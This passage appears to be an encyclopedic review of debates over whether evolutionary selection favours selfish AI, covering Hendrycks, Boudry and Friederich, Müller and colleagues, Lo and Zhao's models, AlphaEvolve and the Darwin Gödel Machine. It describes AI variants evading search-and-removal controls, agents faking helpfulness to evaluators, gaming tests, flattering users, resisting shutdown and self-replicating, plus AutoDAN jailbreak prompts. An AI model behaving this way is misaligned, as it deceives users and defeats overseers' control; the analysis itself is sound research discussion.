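The third dimension is what biologists call the smoothness of the fitness landscape. A population can improve through many small steps on a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one almost every small change makes things worse, as when a random edit breaks a computer program. The fourth dimension matters because selection can't improve a trait that has no effect on success. By requiring Internet Explorer for some websites, Microsoft gave it an advantage that had little to do with the browser's quality.

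The fifth dimension is whether transmission is vertical or horizontal. Animals get their genes from their parents (vertical), while AI companies also copy ideas from their rivals (horizontal). Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. This is doubtful, because bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours, and antibiotic resistance often spreads faster as a result. A trick that keeps customers hooked could also spread faster if every company were free to copy it.

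Boudry and Friederich's main argument is that engineers have foresight. Engineers understand something about AI systems, so they can predict the effects of some changes and redesign whole components instead of waiting for lucky accidents. They can also choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this choice matters more, because even random variation produces quite different results when an intelligent selector decides what counts as success. They consider a process less Darwinian the more it is guided by intelligent planning.

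They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He includes selection by people when he shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But his examples of selfishness, such as the lions, come from selection that nobody directs, so we can't infer from them what breeders will produce.

### Dogs and domestication

Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main example. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient. When a dog attacks humans, people often kill it or prevent it from breeding. This breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it favours something close to the opposite of selfishness.

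By their standard, human control of reproduction, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated, at least when the paper was written, because companies decided which models to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry repeats this argument in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), part of his exchange with Müller and colleagues over their PNAS article.

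Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because breeders may want dangerous traits. People have bred dogs to fight, and some of these dogs attack their owners. An army could likewise breed AI systems to kill as effectively as possible while keeping complete control over which ones it copied.

Whether selection favours selfish AI also depends on what the breeder can see. Farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing how heredity worked, and new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI developers are in a similar position, because they can't fully explain why their models behave as they do. But they reply that selection isn't blind just because the breeder doesn't understand the mechanism, and that accidents of this kind don't systematically favour selfishness. That seems right about the potatoes, since being poisonous didn't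 make growers more likely to choose them, but harmful traits that do appeal to people are a bigger problem.

### Aircraft, reactors and customer satisfaction

Hendrycks would reply to the dog example that breeders can be choosy, while AI companies have to keep up with their rivals. Boudry and Friederich answer him with the history of other dangerous technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and accidents were expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

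Hendrycks also uses aviation to argue for regulating AI, citing a 95% fall in deaths on American commercial flights over 20 years. So both sides agree that competition can be compatible with safety, but disagree about whether AI will get the kind of customers and regulators that aircraft got.

The comparison with aircraft is open to doubt. An aircraft has one main job and a fairly well-understood list of ways to fail, while AI systems have many uses and their failures are harder to predict. Boudry and Friederich think this difference makes AI harder to regulate, but they don't see why it would favour selfishness. The visibility of failures may matter more. A plane crash is public and investigators can usually find the cause, but if an assistant gives a million people slightly worse advice, none of them may notice.

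Human Progress argues that current pressures mostly favour unselfish AI, because customers want safety and accuracy, and a company whose chatbot encourages suicide will rush to react. This is good evidence that companies respond to failures people notice, but much weaker evidence that they correct harms customers enjoy.

### Cowen's demand for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he had published plenty of purely verbal arguments himself, but that a formal model would be very useful in this case. Economics and evolutionary biology have many such models, and he asked why Hendrycks, who he said put the probability of doom above 80%, hadn't applied them to AI.

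Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so it isn't obvious that ruthlessness would spread. The second is that people can control AI systems with incentives, much as they do employees. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants an agent to act on its behalf but can't watch everything the agent does. The usual solution is to tie the agent's reward to results. If AI systems shirked anyway, people might stop investing in them.

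Even a simple model shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose a firm offers two versions of an assistant to similar groups of customers. The candid version points out flaws in a customer's plans, and the flattering version praises them. After a month, the candid version has kept 90% of its customers and the flattering version 93%. The firm keeps whichever version retains more customers, so it discards the candid one, gives everyone the flattering one and starts testing small changes to it.

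The firm picks the flattering version at the first comparison. If it instead kept both versions, starting with equal numbers of customers, and let customers leave at those rates, 69% of the remaining customers would have the flattering version after two years. In this case, the firm's deliberate selection spreads the harmful trait faster than the market would.

Now suppose that a fraction d of the customers who would otherwise have stayed with the flattering version discover each month that its praise has misled them, and leave. The share it keeps is then

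0.93 × (1 − d).

This falls below 90% when d exceeds about 3.2%. If 5% of them find out each month, the firm keeps the candid version, and if only 1% do, it keeps the flattering one. Cowen is right that a model has to include what people want, but that doesn't guarantee a good result. Customers get an assistant that pleases them, and whether it also serves their interests depends on how much they find out.

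His second assumption has a similar limit. The firm could reward results by counting a customer as a success only if the plan worked a year later. But it would have to wait a year to find out, and it might lose customers to a competitor in the meantime. The incentives in this example worked, since the assistant did exactly what the firm rewarded, but the firm's aim differed from its customers' interests.

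This model leaves out most of what Hendrycks worries about, including AI systems that control their own copying. Researchers have since published formal models of control over AI reproduction and run market experiments with language-model agents.

### Two meanings of selfishness

The flattering assistant is selfish in the biological sense because its behaviour leads the firm to make more copies of it and harms its users by giving them bad advice. It needn't be selfish in the everyday sense of wanting something for itself. It only has to praise users more often than its rival does, and it might have no information about other versions or about the firm counting customers.

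Selfish motives and behaviour that helps a system spread are two kinds of selfishness, and either can occur without the other. An assistant might want very much to survive but go about it so clumsily that customers leave and the firm deletes it.

Hendrycks explicitly defines selfishness by behaviour, whatever the motive. But his definition is so broad that he counts an AI system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves a person without a job. By that standard, pocket calculators were selfish when they replaced people who did sums for a living, so showing that competition favours selfishness doesn't show that AI will be dangerous. He also moves beyond behaviour when he concludes that selfish AI systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". The flattering assistant is no evidence for that, since it could behave as it does without any motive for or against cooperating.

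Boudry and Friederich use the stricter meaning, in which an advanced AI system is selfish if its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. They admit that one can call any successful breed selfish in a looser sense. For instance, one could say that the genes of cocker spaniels trick humans into copying them by producing floppy ears. But Boudry and Friederich consider such talk pointless when we already know that people like floppy ears.

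That is fair to spaniels, whose owners get what they want and lose little, but less fair to the assistant, whose users would object if they understood the effect on them. The biological meaning is useful because it draws attention to who loses. Still, one could describe the case without the word "selfish" by saying that the firm selected for retention and flattery increased along with it.

How much the argument must assume about AI systems' motives depends on its conclusion. Biological selfishness is enough to show that competition can spread AI systems that leave people worse off. It may also be enough to show that AI systems would be hard to withdraw, since a firm that removed the flattering assistant would lose customers to any rival that still offered one. But showing that AI systems would plot against their overseers requires explaining where the plotting comes from, and a preference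 for praise doesn't explain it.

Competition could also produce selfish motives, but only if they changed behaviour in ways that won more copies. A firm that looks at retention can't select for a wish that has no effect on it. If a wish to survive led an assistant to discover new ways of keeping people, perhaps by making them feel guilty when they tried to cancel, the firm's rule would favour it. The same rule would equally favour an assistant that had picked up the habit from its training examples and wanted nothing. (There is also a separate argument, which Boudry and Friederich set aside, that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to avoid being switched off. It doesn't depend on evolution.)

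Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that AI systems might hide their selfishness from the people who select them. They reply that a system must already be selfish to have something to hide, so the objection is close to circular. This reply works for deliberate deception, but Ofria's digital organisms passed his test without having any intentions to conceal. They did not reproduce during the test, then reproduced quickly outside it. Boudry and Friederich add that nobody has explained why designers would fail to notice and stop a gradual build-up of selfishness. Ofria did notice what his organisms were doing, but his first attempt to correct it failed.

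In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (Philosophy of Science, 2026), Ramsey and Tao also argue that the danger of evolving AI does not depend on its being selfish. The flattering assistant supports this view, because it can do harm without any selfish motive. Even if a designer removed every wish for survival from a population of AI systems, the firm would still copy the ones that happened to keep customers by harmful means.

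### What both sides fear

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous if AI systems reproduced without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They would expect such systems to have an animal-like drive to survive and to resist being changed or switched off. In this case selection could produce selfish motives, because no breeder would be there to remove them.

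The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines an army hoping to breed the ultimate soldier. It builds a huge wall around a robot factory and thousands of square miles of land. Inside, millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. People set up the contest but don't choose the winners, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

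Hendrycks thinks competition is already pushing AI development toward undirected natural selection, because companies give AI systems more independence in order to keep up with rivals. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling case that an ordinary market would do this, though they don't rule out that a reckless experiment or an accidental release could.

The philosophers also doubt that AI systems outside human control would evolve blindly for long, since very intelligent systems could design their own successors rather than leave the matter to chance. But this planning might not help humans, because the plans might not include us. It might not free the AI systems from competition either. Hendrycks points out that systems able to edit their own values could choose to value only spreading, and that systems which valued anything else would tend to lose ground to them. He calls this fitness convergence.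 Bostrom described the same problem in 2004, but here some of the systems would cause it on purpose.

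## Whether humans can keep control of AI reproduction (2026)

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how close AI is to reproducing without human supervision. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI may soon be able to evolve and that such systems would be very hard to control. Boudry responded in the same journal in July, and the three authors replied.

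### Breeders and ecosystems

Some AI research already fits the breeder scenario, in which people choose which variants to copy. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes methods that improve prompts by repeatedly varying and selecting them. It also describes AutoML-Zero, a system that started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

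In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the selection criterion, and variants spread if they persist, capture resources or get around restrictions. The paper describes this as the more dangerous scenario. Its abstract, published by The Living Library, says that selfish replication in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The evidence comes partly from digital worlds such as Tierra.

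They don't think an evolving system would have to be very intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if many of them cooperated.

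According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. This assumes that nothing stops the system's growth first. Tierra's population grew quickly but stopped growing when it filled the memory Ray had given it.

The authors expect AI to evolve quickly by inheriting what earlier versions learned and by taking over functions that already exist elsewhere, as bacteria do with resistance genes from other species. Developers can similarly merge the parameters of two models, or add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes what a model does. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the authors suggest that a language model could work out which function it needs to survive and replicate, then look for code that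 provides it.

Suppose an ability requires two changes that are each useless alone, and each occurs in one copy in a million. In a population of 10 million, about ten copies have each change, but the expected number with both is only 0.00001. If copies can exchange code, a copy with one change only has to find a copy with the other and recognise that the other change is useful.

### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

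Boudry and Friederich argued in their 2025 paper on domestication that breeders can make a species docile. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that animal breeders mostly selected traits that had no effect on human control. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which is much of the reason people can control other species. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes Müller and his colleagues' warning that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

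In terms of Lande's equation, they disagree about a covariance. Suppose breeders apply selection of 0.5 to the trait they want and none to the ability to evade control. If the covariance between the two is 0, as it roughly is for milk, the ability to evade control stays the same. If it is 0.6, that ability rises by 0.3 per generation, although nobody selected for it. (The numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured such a covariance for AI.)

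Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for ability for decades. They now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that such a desire would have to be programmed or evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection.

He is probably right that ability and desire are separate. But a chess program's skill gives it no means of evading anyone, because it only outputs moves. An agent that writes code and operates computers has such means and may use them without any desire to escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly looking for clues about how a test calculated their scores.

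Control also depends on how many people breed AI. Anyone can download, modify and copy an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking.

Boudry objects that breeding is still breeding when many people do it independently. Many farmers produced medieval crops without a central programme, and dogs became more varied because their owners wanted different things. He blames people who breed an AI system for crime, just as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes.

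That point about responsibility is fair, and it counts against the idea that all AI systems will evolve the same selfish traits. But it doesn't settle whether people can stop a harmful variant. If 1,000 groups have copies and 999 delete theirs, the remaining group can still supply everyone else, because each group controls only its own copies.

### Why imperfect control selects for escape

An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches. If a few happen to be resistant, they survive and multiply, and their descendants replace the ones that died. Resistance spreads because the drug changes which bacteria leave descendants, even if it didn't cause the mutation that makes them resistant.

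Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect attempts to control evolving AI to have the same effect unless they work perfectly. Suppose people repeatedly search for unapproved copies of a program. Each search removes 90% of ordinary copies but only 50% of a variant that is harder to find. The variant starts as one copy in 10,000. After each search, every surviving copy of either kind becomes four.

| Rounds of searching | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
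|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 63,994 | 800 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 6,400 | 61% |
| 9 | 262 | 51,200 | 99.5% |

Half of the evasive copies survive each round, compared with a tenth of the ordinary ones, so the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies increases fivefold each round. After six rounds, the total population has fallen by 99%, but the evasive variant makes up 61% of what remains. The population then recovers and passes its original size in the fourteenth round, so a sharp fall in the number of copies doesn't show that the search has almost succeeded.

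The 61% would be the same at any rate of regrowth, as long as both kinds regrow equally, but the number of copies would change. If each survivor became only 1.5 copies, the evasive variant would shrink by a quarter every round. It would still come to dominate the population as the population died out.

So control can work even while it selects for variants that escape it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete. In the example, control only has to remove every variant faster than it regrows. With fourfold regrowth, that means removing more than 75% of each variant in every round. This is difficult because nobody knows in advance how evasive the next variant will be.

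### Computer worms as a natural experiment

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. But in his PNAS commentary he calls the paper's account of how close this is "overstated", and in the longer online version he expects a lasting arms race instead of a catastrophe.

In the discussion below that version, Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-copying software. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Worms and viruses have circulated since the 1980s, and some alter their own code to avoid detection. They now have billions of machines to infect and have caused damage, but they haven't taken over the internet. Feral AI would also have to steal computing power from owners who want it for themselves,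 while a whole industry tried to find and remove it.

This is good evidence that self-copying software doesn't automatically overwhelm its surroundings, but weaker evidence about evolution. As Ray noted, almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so new kinds of worm come mainly from programmers. Even a worm that alters its own code usually follows a method its programmer supplied. Defenders have had decades of practice against software that people designed, but little against software that evolves by itself.

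The record may also be a poor guide to worms that use AI. Scientific American reports that researchers built a prototype in an isolated environment, using a freely available model, and that such worms are not limited to exploiting a single weakness. AI models have also reportedly copied themselves in laboratory tests. Müller and colleagues say this is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

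Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. He grants that early humans wiped out many large animals, but points out that feral AI would face capable domesticated AI rather than slow-witted mammals. His argument from parasites is strongest while AI needs people. A parasite that kills its only host dies too, but an AI system that could maintain its own computers would not have that reason to spare us.

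### Precaution, rare failures and deception

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration set out for environmental harm. Under this principle, when damage could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further and argue that, because some experts think society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

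Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the principle tends to leave out what people lose by doing without a technology. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also cites the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule.

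Unlike a rule that considers only the worst outcome, the Rio wording allows for his concern, because it asks for cost-effective measures. The difference matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support and which would leave most useful AI unaffected. It matters much more for central control over every copy of every model, which would restrict a lot of ordinary research.

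The paper's second point is that people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning how they behave, because nobody will understand their inner workings well enough to judge those instead. Tests of behavior can miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If people then use the system for 10 million tasks, they should expect about 100 failures.

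Boudry replies that animal breeders have always worked this way. But a dog's rare and dangerous temperament is confined to that dog, while a model's rare flaw is present in every exact copy, and a breeder can distribute a million copies before anyone encounters the flaw.

Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry disagrees, arguing that real deception benefits the deceiver. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no conscious plan, but its genes spread because the pattern fools predators. He thinks language models produce only the appearance of deception, because fooling people has no effect on whether a deployed model is copied in the future.

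That last claim is too strong. The flattering assistant from the customer example spread because its praise misled users and kept them paying. Boudry is right that companies also retrain models when they catch them misleading people, so deception that people notice may well reduce a model's chances of spreading. But it doesn't much matter for control whether a false statement benefits the system that makes it, because an unsafe copy exists either way if the statement persuades an engineer to approve it.

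### Lo and Zhao's model of dependence

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for food and repairs. Lo and Zhao tested this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026, draft dated November).

Their AI population consists of instances, each of which is a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of a model. An instance can spend all its resources on making more copies, or use part of them to do something useful for people. Instances belong to lineages, and each lineage has an inherited tendency to help. Occasionally a failure hits a whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a flaw in its shared parameters, and people repair some of the instances.

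An AI lineage that depends on people for repairs can still do better by not helping them. If people repair all instances equally, lineages that never help get the same repairs and copy themselves faster. But if people prefer to repair the instances that helped, helping works like insurance. It slows the lineage's copying in normal times but saves part of the lineage when a failure comes.

Suppose people repair only helpers and AI can't repair itself. The share of helpful instances that selection favours is then

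p / c,

up to a maximum of 1, where p is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of resources that helping uses. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping costs 5%, selection favours a lineage in which 40% of instances help.

That share falls to 28% if people repair 90% of helpers but also 10% of the others, and to 3% if, in addition, AI can repair itself one-fifth as well as people can. Moderate independence therefore removes most of the incentive that Butler relied on.

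People's incentive to evaluate AI systems carefully can disappear too. Someone has to do the work of finding out which systems were helpful, but everyone benefits from the result. In the model, people who leave this work to others gain an advantage, so careful evaluation dies out unless those who do it get enough of the benefit.

### When penalties backfire

People can also control AI more directly by limiting how much a system reproduces. Lo and Zhao analysed this in a simpler version of the model, without failures or repairs. Evaluators try to identify instances that serve only themselves, and penalise them by reducing the number of copies they make.

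Of the four types, the self-directed type ignores people and risks the penalty. The compliant type helps people and gives up 10% of its copies to do so. The display type gives up 15% to look helpful without helping, and the escape type gives up 20% to reproduce where evaluators have no control. Evaluators misjudge 10% of self-directed and compliant instances. The table shows how many copies each type makes, relative to a self-directed instance that receives no penalty.

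| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Ignoring people and accepting the risk is the best strategy with a 10% penalty, while complying is best with a 30% penalty. But evaluators sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake, and with a 90% penalty those mistakes do so much damage that pretending to help works better. Compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%.

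Regulators don't always need to keep penalties moderate, because the upper limit in Lo and Zhao's formula rises as evaluators make fewer errors. If evaluators halve their error rate to 5%, compliance beats the other types even under a 100% penalty. But if pretending takes less effort than helping, no penalty makes compliance the winner. Ofria's organisms were of the display type. In this model, strict control therefore depends on evaluators being accurate and hard to fool.

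### What happens when control ends

Selection continues after people lift the penalties. If people help all AI instances equally from then on, an instance's helpfulness reduces its reproduction and brings no advantage. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helpfulness reduces reproduction by 5% per cycle and AI goes through 50 cycles in one human generation. By the end, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

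The decline can be hard to see at first. Suppose 99% of instances are helpful when control ends and the rest are self-directed. After one human generation, 88% are still helpful, but after two, only 37% are.

A reader of Boudry's post wrote that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI that escaped might likewise stay docile for a while. Lo and Zhao's simulations fit this, although they assume that people still favour helpful instances to some extent. In three cases, the average tendency to help remained at 87% or more in the first human generation after control ended, but selection would eventually have reduced it to between 20% and 48%.

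People may not survive even if AI is somewhat helpful. In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. If AI can grow quickly without human repairs and too little of its activity is helpful, the human population falls towards zero. If AI can't recover from failures without people, it can't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers collapse as people decline. The outcome also depends on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing in 52% of cases.

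These results are not forecasts. The model assumes that self-directed AI harms people, so it provides no evidence that such AI would. Lo and Zhao say that the main quantities are hard to estimate, and they leave out the companies that decide which systems to build. The model is most useful for distinguishing between making the AI population helpful and keeping it helpful, because a period of strict control can do the first without giving the AI any reason to stay helpful.

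### When a system can become a lineage

A regulator who wants to control AI reproduction first has to recognise it. Rana and Singh, whose letter appeared in PNAS in July, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
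- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
- Some variants do better than others because of rewards, test scores, profit, popularity or success at evading control.
- The system can act outside itself, for instance through a browser, a cloud service or a robot.

The first four amount to Lewontin's conditions plus a means of copying. The fifth concerns how far the consequences can spread. Tierra had the first four but no access to the outside world. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 had plenty of access to it, and their notes outlasted them, but agents that did well did not leave more copies of themselves than the others. Neither system had all five, although one can imagine adding what was missing.

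Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, like the pedigrees dog breeders keep. The records would list each version's prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Other rules would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would let developers revoke a variant after its release.

Such records could help a developer find every descendant of a flawed model. They wouldn't cover versions made by people who modify an open-weight model and keep no records. The letter also calls for measurable thresholds but mostly supplies prohibitions and categories. It doesn't specify how much variation, or how many unsupervised generations, would make a system risky enough to need these controls.

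### AI systems that help build their successors

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If an AI system does much of the work of producing the next one, AI may seem to have started reproducing.

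*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* rejects that description, arguing that self-improvement "is not replication" and that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human intervention and get better at it. By this standard, Claude's work on its successors is design, because people still decide whether to train and release a new model.

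Design and evolution can occur together, since a change that Claude proposes can be one of the variants that selection acts on. Claude's successor may also inherit something from Claude, for example if it learns from text that Claude wrote.

The 26% figure measures who does the research, not who controls reproduction. Suppose Claude proposes ten changes and Anthropic's staff test them and keep one. Claude supplies the variation, but the staff are still the breeders because they choose what to keep. If Claude also designs the tests, it has some influence over what counts as success. If it chooses the winner and deploys it without approval, the staff are no longer the breeders. A company could move from the first arrangement to the last with little change in the share of research that AI leads.

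The same distinction applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such systems are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people do the selecting, because agents get the chance to produce offspring mainly by doing well on programming tests that people chose. But the agents' ability to modify themselves grows under that selection, and they would keep it if someone removed the tests.

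### Is this a major transition?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could become a new major transition in evolution, or "Life 2.0". Szathmáry developed the idea of major transitions with the biologist John Maynard Smith in 1995. They defined these transitions mainly as changes in how organisms store and transmit information. They also noticed that after many of these transitions, things that used to reproduce independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

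*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives the example of complex cells, which most likely arose when a bacterium and another single-celled organism combined. Both partners' ancestors could live and reproduce alone, but their descendants can't. The article also says critics found the original list of eight transitions inconsistent because it included human society with language. That was listed because language transmits information in a new way, but people did not lose the ability to reproduce as individuals.

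*Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that the loss of independent reproduction suppresses differences in fitness among the parts, which allows selection to act on differences between the wholes. Sterile ant workers are an example.

The evidence for a transition in AI is strongest on the broader criterion. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper cites growing complexity, new forms of heredity such as merged models, and teams of agents that start to act as units. It also identifies two thresholds that AI hasn't passed, since people still maintain the machines and deployment rules still prevent open-ended evolution.

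AI clearly fails the stricter criterion currently. A company can take an agent out of a team and copy it a million times, so the team hasn't suppressed selection among its members. Open Forum adds that ordinary evolution also produces increases in complexity and new ways of processing information, on a smaller scale. It concludes that current trends aren't yet evidence of a major transition, though a new realm of intelligent life would certainly count as one.

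Alternatively, people and AI may together become the larger whole. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence between humans and AI could eventually make them a single unit of selection. Such a unit would also need heredity. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey considers how parents could supply it by passing a copy of their AI device to each child. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and if some combinations led to more children, selection could favour those combinations.

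This arrangement would face strong competition from ordinary copying. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 cycles of training and deployment in one human generation. If one version gains 10% on its rivals in every cycle, its numbers relative to theirs grow about 117-fold in 50 cycles, before most of the children have children. Selection among AI systems would far outweigh selection among families. To prevent that, people would have to keep AI from spreading except from parent to child, which would require far stricter control over its reproduction than anyone has now.

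## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection (2023–2026)

Lo and Zhao's results come from equations, and most other arguments about evolving AI rely on animals or on much simpler programs. Since 2023, researchers have also put language models through repeated rounds of variation and selection. Some wanted better software and selected for it using a score they defined. Others set up a competition to see which behaviour would spread.

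### A language model as the source of mutations

Random changes usually break ordinary machine code, but a language model trained on working code can suggest changes that often leave a program running. Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced this use of language models in 2023, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes their models as "intelligent mutation operators".

The procedure is a genetic algorithm, except that a controlling program puts a parent's code into a prompt and asks a language model for a new version. Suppose one in 1,000 random edits leaves a program working, compared with one in three of a language model's edits. Then 300 random edits will probably produce no working variant, while 300 of the model's edits will produce about 100.

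The same procedure works on text. Pilgrim and colleagues mention PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve better instructions for language models, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts that get models to break their safety rules.

A language model's rewriting habits can also change a population of prompts. If the model tends to add detail, the prompts will become more detailed even without selection. To separate this effect from selection, an experiment needs a control group in which the model rewrites prompts but their success doesn't affect which ones are copied.

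### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that breeds programs. A fast model proposes many changes, and a stronger one proposes fewer, better ones. Automatic evaluators score the resulting programs, most of which nobody inspects, and a database determines which ones go into later prompts. The user typically supplies the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the "fitness function".

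One program produced by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources by scheduling work better, according to Google DeepMind's own figures. Another sped up an important calculation in the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

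The method has since spread. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company FM Logistic used the system on routing problems like those that ant algorithms address, and made its delivery routes 10.4% more efficient. Google Cloud made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source counterpart that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

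People still have to work out what to reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some users also check the winning solution by a different method. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the researchers evolved a program that searches for a limit on how fast the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. They then recomputed the program's best result using exact fractions, so that rounding errors couldn't produce a false record. The simulated aircraft brakes that exploited a numerical overflow would have failed a check like this.

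In the same project, each new program started its search from its parent's best solution, a form of Lamarckian inheritance.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's language models rewrite other programs, while the agents in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each change instead.

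They started with one simple programming agent, which ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had tools for running commands and editing files. The system then went through 80 rounds of the following cycle:

1. A controlling program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring, but no agent's chance is zero.
2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
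3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The controlling program tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

An agent that loses the ability to edit code is sterile, like von Neumann's machine after most changes to its working parts.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the improvement came from better tools and working methods. For example, later agents could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting all of it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%.

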